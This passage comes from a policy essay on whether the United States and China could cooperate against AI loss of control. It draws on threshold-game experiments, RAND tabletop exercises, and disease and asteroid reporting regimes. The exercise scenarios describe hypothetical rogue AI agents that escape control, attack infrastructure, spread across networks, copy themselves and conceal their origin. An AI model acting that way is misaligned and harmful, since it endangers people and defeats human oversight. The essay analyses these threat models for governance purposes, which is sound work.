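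If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip after the 100th lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Each student has €15 at stake, so that reduction is worth 15 cents to each of them, and the chip also earns them 5 cents each. A student who buys a chip for €1 therefore gets back only 20 cents, while the group of ten gains €2, which puts the students in a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is known, the last few chips determine whether disaster happens, but under this uncertainty each chip reduces the risk too little to seem worth its price to the buyer.

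By the same reasoning, cooperation should survive a small amount of uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that it should hold as long as the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. They compared five ranges, with 100 students in each. The second column below gives the result of the arithmetic above for each range.

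| Where the threshold could lie | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, at the point where a chip stops being worth its price. In the second row, the six groups that were not certain of safety still had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. In the three rows below, only one group out of thirty reduced the risk at all, by 7 percentage points. Trust collapsed too. Students who knew the threshold, or nearly knew it, used their pledges to tell the others what they would do, while students facing a wide range of possible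 thresholds used them mainly to coax the others into paying. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a second confirmation.

Governments dealing with AI are far from the conditions at the top of this table. They do not know how capable a system must be before humans could lose control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that, and they cannot even agree on a range. The closest laboratory condition is ambiguity, in which players know neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold, and that ambiguity was especially damaging.

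The arithmetic gives some reason for hope, because the tolerable range grows with the size of the loss. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would be about 158 chips instead of 16, and even the range from 100 to 200 would leave an assurance game. Governments that believed losing control would be a catastrophe on that scale could cooperate without knowing where the threshold was. They would need to agree that the loss would probably be enormous, but not on its exact size, since uncertainty about the size did not harm cooperation in the experiment.

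The other reason is the number of players. A chip that is worth 20 cents to each player is worth €2 to a group of ten but only 40 cents to a pair. Buying a chip therefore leaves the buyer worse off but benefits the group at any price between 20 cents and €2 with ten players, but only between 20 and 40 cents with two. Similarly, with fewer countries, each country's interest is closer to the interest of all. This favours talks between the United States and China alone, as long as those two do most of the dangerous work.

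Barrett and Dannenberg drew a different lesson. They argued that if the first country to stray does not reliably suffer natural consequences, a treaty has to impose penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside it. Governments could likewise agree on a limit for AI systems and treat it as the danger line. But a country could cross a negotiated line and suffer nothing, at least at first, so the others would need ways to detect and penalize the breach. A treaty against a shared danger would then need much of the verification and enforcement used in arms control.

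### Warnings and promises

Governments might learn from a narrow escape where the danger lies. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such a warning on 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They used Milinski's format of six players, ten rounds and a starting sum of 40, here $40 each, but a group whose contributions fell short of the threshold was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty began knowing only that it lay between $0 and $240.

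After five rounds, twenty of those thirty groups received an unexpected warning. Ten received a vague one, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and ten a precise one, that it lay between $108 and $132. Hurlstone and his co-authors found that nine of the ten informed groups paid at least $120, compared with three of the ten that received no warning, four of the ten with the vague warning and seven of the ten with the precise one. The gap between three and seven is encouraging, but with so few groups it could be chance. Even after the precise warning, only two groups paid the $132 ($22 a player) that would have guaranteed their safety.

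An AI incident would therefore help cooperation most if it showed fairly precisely which kinds of system are dangerous and under what conditions. A vague scare might change little. This gives governments a reason to share an incident's technical details as well as the fact that it happened, even though those details are what a rival would most want.

Talking also helps groups cooperate. In a game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software forced three poor players to pay the maximum in the early rounds and three rich players to pay nothing. Groups that could not make pledges stayed in that pattern. When players could make pledges, the rich ones offered to make up for the others' smaller means, and groups avoided the disaster much more often. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results even in culturally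 mixed groups, although it did not sway determined free riders. In both cases, the players could all lose if the group failed, and they had little to fear from each other.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's (2013) experiment, players who faced an uncertain threshold for dangerous climate change cooperated more than players who faced gradual change with no threshold. Describing AI as a shared danger might therefore produce some restraint, even if not enough.

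These games probably make cooperation look easier than it would be in an AI race. A state that refuses to slow down might hope to win a lasting advantage over its rivals, whereas a student who refused to pay saved at most a few euros and gained no power over the others. In most of the games the players also had equal money, and each represented only themselves. The experiments are good evidence about how an unknown threshold affects people who would otherwise cooperate, but they cannot show how strong that effect would be in Washington or Beijing.

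### What the public thinks

Governments also have to win public support at home for an agreement with a rival. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the same sentence. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, while about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

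These figures measure concern, not which kind of diplomacy people want. The sentence pairs a danger that states mostly handle through disease control with one they handle through arms control. Voters could agree with it, and experts could sign it, whether they wanted an AI equivalent of the World Health Organization, a treaty with Beijing or a bigger American deterrent.

People's answers differ more on who should make the rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans showed no clear preference. Support for international rules is therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most for frontier AI.

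Respondents who saw AI as riskier more strongly favoured safety over innovation. The preference for international rules was stronger among people who support cooperation on global problems even when it reduces national sovereignty. A person can hold one attitude without the other, so someone who fears AI but distrusts foreigners may want very strict domestic rules, and fear alone would not lead them to support talks with a rival.

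*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, found that people who saw AI as risky were more willing to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Some respondents may call AI risky when they only mean that it is important, or strategic cues may turn worries about military AI into support for having it. The survey could not separate these explanations, but the second would weaken the case for expecting public alarm to favour restraint.

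*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses an American survey to study perceived risk, trust and support for regulation. The researchers acknowledge that their data could not test cause and effect, a common problem with such surveys, and that questions focused on the risks of AI may have steered people's answers.

None of these surveys tests whether calling AI a common danger wins support for cooperation or merely appeals to people who already favour it. Researchers could test this by telling one randomly chosen group that the United States and China are racing for powerful AI, telling another that both could lose control of it, and asking everyone whether Washington should share safety information with Beijing. Even if the second group were more supportive, the result would have limits, because respondents bear no responsibility for a bad deal and would not have heard an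 opponent attack it.

### Rogue AI in the Situation Room

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to such a comparison, because they use the same platform for scenarios about a Chinese programme and scenarios about an escaped AI. Each two-hour exercise involves ten to 16 people, who need no preparation. They play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The group discusses what to recommend, learns how the crisis has developed, and discusses it again. Note-takers record the arguments as well as the decisions.

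The scenario nearest to loss of control is Robot Insurgency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs over two months from the spring of that year. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 11 consisted entirely of officials, while another group of 12 included only one.

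The exercise begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In every run the players argued over likely culprits, and nearly everything else they wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

If China had launched the attack, the players regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the system could spread. The players saw that these plans were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around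 Taiwan while asking Chinese engineers for help.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But the players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to act more aggressively. The days before anyone identifies the attacker are therefore the most dangerous for relations with Beijing, and an AI system that had escaped control would not identify itself as the attacker.

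In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, and that their goals are unknown. Participants in all four runs then said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

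The players saw a common threat, but the first thing they wanted for dealing with China was a discreet line of communication between the two rivals, a tool of strategic stability. They also wanted plans for rapid diplomacy with other countries. Although they had learned that China was not behind the attack, they still did not trust it, and they asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting America's weakness while it fought the AI.

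The players also had to deal with the government's dependence on the private sector. AI companies have much of the expertise needed to understand a rogue system, and other firms own the affected networks and machines, some of them abroad. The players were unsure whether the government should build its own capacity to analyse AI models or arrange to borrow it from the laboratories. A channel between two foreign ministries would reach none of these companies unless the governments brought them in beforehand.

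The players wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, whether the attack was an accident, and how to capture versions of the model for study. If the agents came from a Chinese laboratory, keeping a promise of openness would require Beijing to admit it and perhaps hand over details of one of its most valuable technologies. Washington would face the same choice if the model were American.

RAND told the players in the second turn that a rogue AI was responsible. A real government would have to establish this itself, perhaps while China denied involvement, as it would whether or not it was guilty. A back channel would be most useful if Beijing could use it to send something Americans could check, such as evidence that the same agents were attacking Chinese networks. The crisis was also worse in the second turn, so differences between the turns could reflect the scale of the disaster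 as well as the attacker's identity. The players' discussion of suspects in the first turn is better evidence of the effect of identity, because only the supposed culprit varied.

### When the danger is a Chinese programme

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise. It begins with American intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says that it has achieved artificial general intelligence itself and asks for the government's support.

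Some players treated threats to humanity as less serious than the threat of falling behind China, and they recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Others stressed the safety risks and were willing to give up some of America's lead for an entente, or understanding, with China. The longer players expected the first country's advantage to last, the more seriously they considered options that might help American AI but damage stability between the two countries.

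All of these players had the same briefing about China, but they disagreed about the size of the prize and the danger of the race, the two quantities that decide the game in theory. The Robot Insurgency scenario removed that disagreement by making the danger undeniable, and all the groups wanted to work with Beijing. The contrast suggests that officials readily accept the common-threat framing after a loss of control but argue about it beforehand, when an agreement could still prevent one.

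A third scenario, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), combines an accident with an arms race. Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The danger here is misuse of AI. In ten runs with 119 participants, the players gave highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which are ordinary public health tools. With other states seeking similar weapons, they also debated what should count as a threshold for escalation and deterrence.

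All the players in the RAND exercises are on the American side, so no one plays Beijing. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That makes it a reasonable opponent for practising cyber defence, but it would be a poor guide to whether Chinese leaders would answer a call about a rogue AI, because the record it learned from contains no such case.

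RAND's sample also leans towards people who already take AI seriously. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, others who had shown an interest in it, and analysts who knew the field. A sceptical cabinet might take longer to believe in a rogue AI, or refuse to. RAND also did not assign groups at random to different culprits. The exercises can show which questions decide a choice and which tools officials find missing, but four or six runs are too few to show how often a government would choose one response over another.

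*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises on related problems that used the same method with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 people played a cabinet. Criminals were exploiting an AI model whose developer the government had funded. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost any leverage it had gained by controlling the first developer.

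The European players debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They knew little beyond what the developer chose to tell them, so a government in their position might have had no reliable warning to give a foreign counterpart. They also found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, and wanted multilateral arrangements that governments could activate quickly when one began.

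## What pandemic and asteroid cooperation achieved

States already have standing arrangements for epidemics and asteroids like those the European players wanted, and people who see loss of control as a common hazard often cite them. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points out in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that states with very different world views have worked together against infectious disease and the thinning of the ozone layer. He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even Washington and Beijing to negotiate. It has usually been enough to get states to work together on disease control, although governments have often kept quiet about their own outbreaks.

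### Two rivals against smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) that the world eradicate smallpox. The assembly adopted the goal a year later, but the campaign intensified only in 1967, when the disease was still endemic in about 30 countries and infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. The American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson ran it from Geneva. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which could survive tropical heat, and the United States paid for the work in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977.

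Every affected country had to take part in eradicating smallpox, because eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link good in Barrett's typology. Countries had to disclose little beyond where the cases were, and the campaign paid rewards to people who reported a case. The campaign cost about $300 million. The United States alone had been spending roughly half that every year on vaccinating its own people and checking travellers, so eradication soon paid for itself.

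An agreement on AI would be harder to reach. The smallpox campaign already had a working vaccine and needed to deliver it, but nobody yet has a dependable way to control very capable AI. The smallpox virus also had no commercial value, unlike AI.

Smallpox had military value, and cooperation did not extend to its use as a weapon. While the Soviet Union was donating vaccine, its military was developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1971 ten people caught the disease in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. Soviet doctors contained the outbreak, but Moscow did not tell WHO, and Western researchers learned of it only about 30 years later. A former Soviet chief sanitary physician has said that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea caused it.

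A government can therefore work sincerely against a shared danger while concealing its own part in it. This was possible with vaccines because a dose revealed nothing about the weapons programme. Keeping the two separate is harder with AI because safety and capabilities are entangled, so a safety technique may reveal something about how its developer builds models.

### Why honest states get punished

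SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, exposed how weak the international rules on reporting outbreaks were. When it appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, the rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. China did not do so until February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad. Officials went on understating the number of cases in Beijing until an army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, publicly contradicted them. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. Before the epidemic ended that summer, more than 8,000 people had caught the disease and 774 had died.

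States rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might spread disease across borders. A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, according to the amended text published by the Council of the EU. It must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The duty applies whatever the cause, so a government can report an outbreak without first admitting how it began. WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask the government to explain.

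The 24-hour deadline for reporting an event to WHO begins only when officials have assessed the event, so a government that is slow to assess it can be slow to report it. In the COVID-19 outbreak, for example, WHO learned of the first cluster on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of the Wuhan health authorities. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus within days, but the world saw the genome only on 11 January 2020, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. On 20 January, officials confirmed that the virus was passing between people. A deadline for AI incidents would have the same weakness if it started when a company finished its investigation, because the company would not have to report a strange log it never investigated.

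Governments that report outbreaks quickly often suffer for it. When Botswana and South Africa identified the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in 2021, other countries banned travel from all of southern Africa. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?*, from October 2026, concludes that hiding an outbreak is economically rational when reporting it does this much damage.

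Uganda had a similar experience in 2026. It confirmed an Ebola outbreak on 15 May and had recorded 19 cases by early June. Its health ministry said 14 of these were people who had come from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo or their caregivers. The United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in Uganda, and Canada, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and others also imposed restrictions. According to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026), WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called these restrictions unnecessary because Uganda was reporting openly. Uganda had meanwhile suspended flights, buses and boats to and from Congo for 30 days. By mid-November the Congolese epidemic had reached more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

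Some invented figures illustrate the incentive. Suppose a health ministry finds a few cases that, if it says nothing, have a 10 per cent chance of growing into an epidemic that would cost the country $5 billion. Reporting the cases would bring enough foreign help to prevent the epidemic, but also travel bans that cost the country $1 billion. Silence would cost it $0.5 billion on average, half as much as reporting. The epidemic might also cost the rest of the world $200 billion, but the ministry's country would not bear that cost.

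Outsiders can make a report more likely in two ways. One is to make it likely that hidden cases will be discovered. If foreigners have an even chance of finding out anyway and imposing the same bans, silence also costs the ministry $1 billion on average, so it gains nothing by hiding the cases. Several independent sources can reveal an outbreak, including hospitals abroad that treat travellers and private networks of doctors who swap rumours.

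The other option is to pay countries that report dangerous outbreaks. Think Global Health proposes a fund for this, modelled on the compensation that governments give farmers for livestock lost to disease. WHO's declaration of an international emergency would trigger the payment. The sums would be fixed in advance so money could arrive within days, with more for poorer countries and nothing for rich ones. A possible drawback is that early reports often don't lead to a declaration. In the example, a guaranteed payment of just over $0.5 billion would make honest reporting worthwhile. If only one early report in ten led to a declaration, the payment would have to exceed $5 billion.

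Neither remedy transfers easily to AI. Outsiders have few ways to learn what happens on a laboratory's computers, although an escaped system that attacked other people's networks would leave traces. Money would matter little to the United States or China, which would mainly fear losing ground to each other. Protecting companies that report promptly from lawsuits or fines might be a closer equivalent to the farmer's compensation.

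The regulations also show how little international authority a powerful state may accept. According to the South Centre (2025), a think tank for developing countries, they bind every member that does not object by a deadline. The latest amendments took effect in September 2025 without the United States, which had formally rejected them in July. HHS (2025), the US health department, said they would let WHO order global lockdowns, although WHO can only recommend such measures. The South Centre thought the rejection misguided and noted that a few other countries had also refused, mainly to protect their sovereignty. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, would probably object at least as strongly to a global body with a say over them.

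### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Countries also argue over who profits from what they share. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to WHO's laboratories, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. States settled that dispute for influenza in 2011, but the COVID-19 pandemic reopened it for other pathogens.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement was meant to prevent a repeat. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It promises rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that result. The details are left to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. WHO has explained that governments cannot sign or ratify the treaty until they agree on the annex. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to agree on it.

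*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposals that were under consideration by July. The African countries want each country or region to keep control of its own samples and raw data, and to give users access only after they accept legally binding terms. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with several kinds of access. Both plans would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and to any sequence made from it, so that others could trace where it came from and who used it.

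States have disagreed more sharply over contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed model contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties to share benefits. European and other industrialised countries replied that blanket duties from the earliest stage of research would slow it down, burden small companies and tempt scientists to bypass the system. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia belong to the Group for Equity, one of the blocs pressing for stronger guarantees. In September nearly all the regional blocs opened a new round by asking for contracts, as Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026).

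*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found that even the definition of the pathogens in question was unsettled at that round. Delegates still had to decide whether to attach a list and whether to leave out influenza. In November Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean countries, summed up the providers' position: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also quotes Tedros's plea that negotiators accept a workable system and improve it later. The round ended on 13 November with a renewed promise to finish in time for the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

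Nobody in these talks doubts that pandemics are dangerous. Millions of people had just died of COVID-19 when the talks began, and the Ebola epidemic was growing while they went on. A shared perception of threat has brought almost every government into the talks, as Greminger hoped, but it still has not produced a working treaty. Countries with few AI companies might make a similar demand, asking for access to the best systems in return for reporting incidents or letting foreign inspectors examine how local firms use a model.

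### The asteroid that might have hit

States have so far had none of these quarrels over asteroid defence. Two bodies run it, which states set up on the recommendation of a United Nations committee around the time a 20-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. Any group with useful telescopes can join, including amateurs. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies, including the American, European, Russian and Chinese ones, to work out how a spacecraft could deflect an object. The group can advise governments but cannot order a mission.

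The two bodies agreed in advance on thresholds for acting. The network issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The space agencies begin to study missions when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in less than 50 years.

The system had its first real trial in early 2025. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had just passed the Earth. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to wreck a city, and it could return on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimates of the chance of impact changed quickly:

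| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 29 January | Just over 1% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The rise looked alarming but was roughly what astronomers expect from an asteroid that is going to miss. Early observations put the object somewhere within a long stretch of space on the day in question, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that stretch that the Earth takes up. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the stretch is a million kilometres long and lies across the Earth, the chance is around 1.3 per cent. When better observations shorten it to 400,000 kilometres with the Earth still inside, the chance goes up to about 3.2 per cent. It falls to almost nothing once the Earth lies outside. (Real calculations give more weight to the middle of the stretch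 than to its ends.)

Governments and the public learned nearly everything at the same time. The network sent its first impact warning on 29 January, and the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs passed it to member states. The warning gave the odds, the likely size, the possible damage and the band of the Earth's surface at risk, which ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. NASA and the European Space Agency each posted their own estimates of the odds online, which peaked at 3.1 and 2.8 per cent respectively. The space agencies discussed the asteroid in early February and chose to wait for better data, and the danger had disappeared before they had to recommend anything.

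Hardly anyone had a reason to hide or exaggerate the threat, because no country owned the asteroid and its discovery gave no one an advantage. A false claim would not have lasted, because other observatories could check the orbit. AI incidents lack all of these features. The closest equivalent to an independent observatory would be a second laboratory that could reproduce a model's dangerous behaviour. It could do this easily with an open-weight model, but would need the owner's permission if the model was secret.

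The agreed thresholds are the easiest part to copy. Astronomers had settled in advance that a 1 per cent chance of impact was worth reporting, so nobody had to decide this during an alarm. They kept their credibility when the odds fell sharply because they had said from the start that this was likely. AI has no measure as clean as a probability of impact, but governments could still agree on a list of events that always require notification, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control.

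### A shield that is also a weapon

Deflecting asteroids carries a risk that spotting them does not. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Nature* that the technology to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Ignoring gravity, about 100 asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that hits. A device that could shift an asteroid's path by that distance could therefore turn about 100 harmless asteroids into weapons for every dangerous one it could stop.

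Sagan and Ostro reasoned that large asteroid impacts are so rare that someone might well be more likely to misuse deflection technology before the next one. They wanted astronomers to keep searching for asteroids, and governments to wait to build deflection systems until there was an asteroid that needed deflecting.

An asteroid would make a poor weapon, though. The attacker would need a suitable object, years to redirect it and very accurate aim, and astronomers around the world could see the attempt. Any state able to do this could probably build a missile instead. NASA has since tested asteroid deflection without causing alarm. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, the small moon of another asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

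The dilemma is more serious when the warning is short or the object is large, because a nuclear explosion may then be the only thing powerful enough to deflect it. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A nuclear deflection would therefore need the agreement of the nuclear powers, who would have to trust one another about the purpose of the launch. A partly successful deflection would also move the point of impact from one country to another, and the second country might call that an attack. Asteroid defence has stayed out of stability talks partly because no large object has yet been on course to hit Earth.

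Sagan and Ostro's advice to watch for asteroids first and build deflection systems later also applies to AI. Rivals could share what they learn about dangerous behaviour while withholding methods that might also make a model more powerful. But an asteroid gives years of notice in which to reconsider and build, while an AI system might not leave rivals time to share the methods they had withheld.

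### Yang's case for the pathogen model

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, the health policy professor Y. Tony Yang (2026) makes the most direct argument for using this record. Yang wrote just after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and complained that critics of the summit were judging it by the wrong model. The two governments had discussed a channel for AI incidents involving national security, by several accounts an open line between two senior officials. Yang traces the idea to the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis. Yang argues that most AI risk is unlike nuclear weapons, which a few states own, keep in known places and control through a chain of command.

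The argument is that AI is spreading too widely for a direct line between two officials to be enough, so the danger calls for an early-warning system staffed by technical people. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of the traffic in what OpenRouter calls the Global South, and American companies use them too.

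Yang is right about open-weight models, in which a hidden flaw could turn up wherever someone runs a copy. The first person to notice the flaw could be an engineer in Nairobi or São Paulo with no access to a hotline. An early warning would help all the other users, just as a pathogen's genetic sequence from one hospital helps every other hospital.

The comparison with pathogens is weaker for the most capable models. OpenRouter's figures show which models developers use through one marketplace, not where a system able to escape human control might first appear. That would most likely be at one of a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, with enormous data centres in largely known locations. In that respect frontier AI is more like missiles than pathogens. If loss of control begins at one of these companies, the American and Chinese governments could together cover most of the sources.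 An escaped system might then spread anywhere, however, and the pathogen model would start to apply.

Disease control also has advantages that controlling AI lacks, according to the blog post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and which doctors increasingly understand, while an AI system could attack computers, infrastructure, markets or political institutions, few of which are robust. Health workers know what to report and to whom. When the post was written, no body existed to receive reports about AI, though the European Union and California have since begun to fill that gap with reporting rules. Laboratory scientists also have a personal reason to follow safety rules because they would be the first to fall ill, a risk that AI developers who skip a test don't face.

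A commenter under the post objected that nobody can judge an analogy as a whole by adding up likenesses and differences. It has to be judged by how it is used. Yang uses the analogy to argue for early warning, and it mostly works for that purpose. It is a much weaker guide to whether states will take part, because of secrecy, military power and blame.

Secrecy is a milder problem in public health than in AI. A virus's genome is nobody's trade secret, at least at first, and the Geneva dispute over benefits concerns products that do not yet exist. An AI model is itself a product, and its parameters and training methods may be its owner's most valuable assets. Reports about AI would therefore have to describe what a system did and leave out most of how it works. That may be enough to warn others, but it will often be too little for them to find the same fault in their own models.

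The military advantage at stake in AI is also larger. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, from the University of Melbourne's Asialink centre, points out that the line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear and that inspectors have long experience of policing it. No such line separates civilian from military AI. The Soviet Union donated smallpox vaccine but hid the outbreak at Aralsk, which suggests how states behave when a hazard is also a weapon.

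Because people build AI models, they can prevent an AI accident at its source in a way they can't prevent a virus from emerging in bats. A government can order a company to stop training a model. But human control also means that someone is to blame when an accident happens. While a natural outbreak can be put down to bad luck, a government that reports an escaped model is admitting that its own regulators or its most prized company failed.

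### The laboratory leak

A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory is a closer analogy to losing control of AI than one that jumps from an animal, because people made or kept it on purpose, for reasons they thought good, and nobody wanted it to get out. The laboratory is usually the first to know of an escape and has the most to lose by disclosing it. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that advances in biology and AI are raising the risk of such accidents, although experts disagree about how much.

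Past leaks suggest that a government's secrecy about a leak depends heavily on what the laboratory was for. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in the building where researchers kept the virus, and became the last person known to die of it. The British authorities reported the case to WHO and held a public inquiry. In 2004 SARS escaped from a virology institute in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. China, which had concealed the original epidemic only a year earlier, told WHO and let its experts help investigate.

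In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and more than 60 people died. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow kept to its story until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that the victims had lived or worked along a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

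Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but the reason for the Soviet lie is plain. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty. An agreement banning certain AI systems could have the same side effect, because a laboratory that was breaking the ban would have a second reason to hide an accident. This is an argument for keeping the duty to report separate from the rules about what states may build, as the health regulations do by requiring notification whatever the origin. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, states wrote a separate treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents.

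Uncertainty about whether a leak happened can also damage cooperation by itself. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from animals or from a laboratory. In 2025 WHO's advisers said they could not settle the question, partly because China had not supplied data they had requested, including early genetic sequences and information about laboratory work in Wuhan. An escaped AI system would immediately raise the same kind of question about its origin, and a government unsure of the answer might prefer not to investigate.

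The Birmingham accident also sped up one of the more successful agreements between the two superpowers. WHO persuaded the dozens of laboratories that held smallpox virus in the mid-1970s to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Since the mid-1980s only two places have officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, and WHO inspects both every two years. Neither government has agreed to destroy its last samples, partly because neither is sure that the other's are the only ones left. But the inspectors check locks, air filters and working practices, which they can do without learning what the scientists hope to discover. Inspectors of AI laboratories could similarly ask whether a system can reach the internet, who can shut it down and how quickly, without seeing its parameters.

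## How nuclear rivals cooperated on accidents

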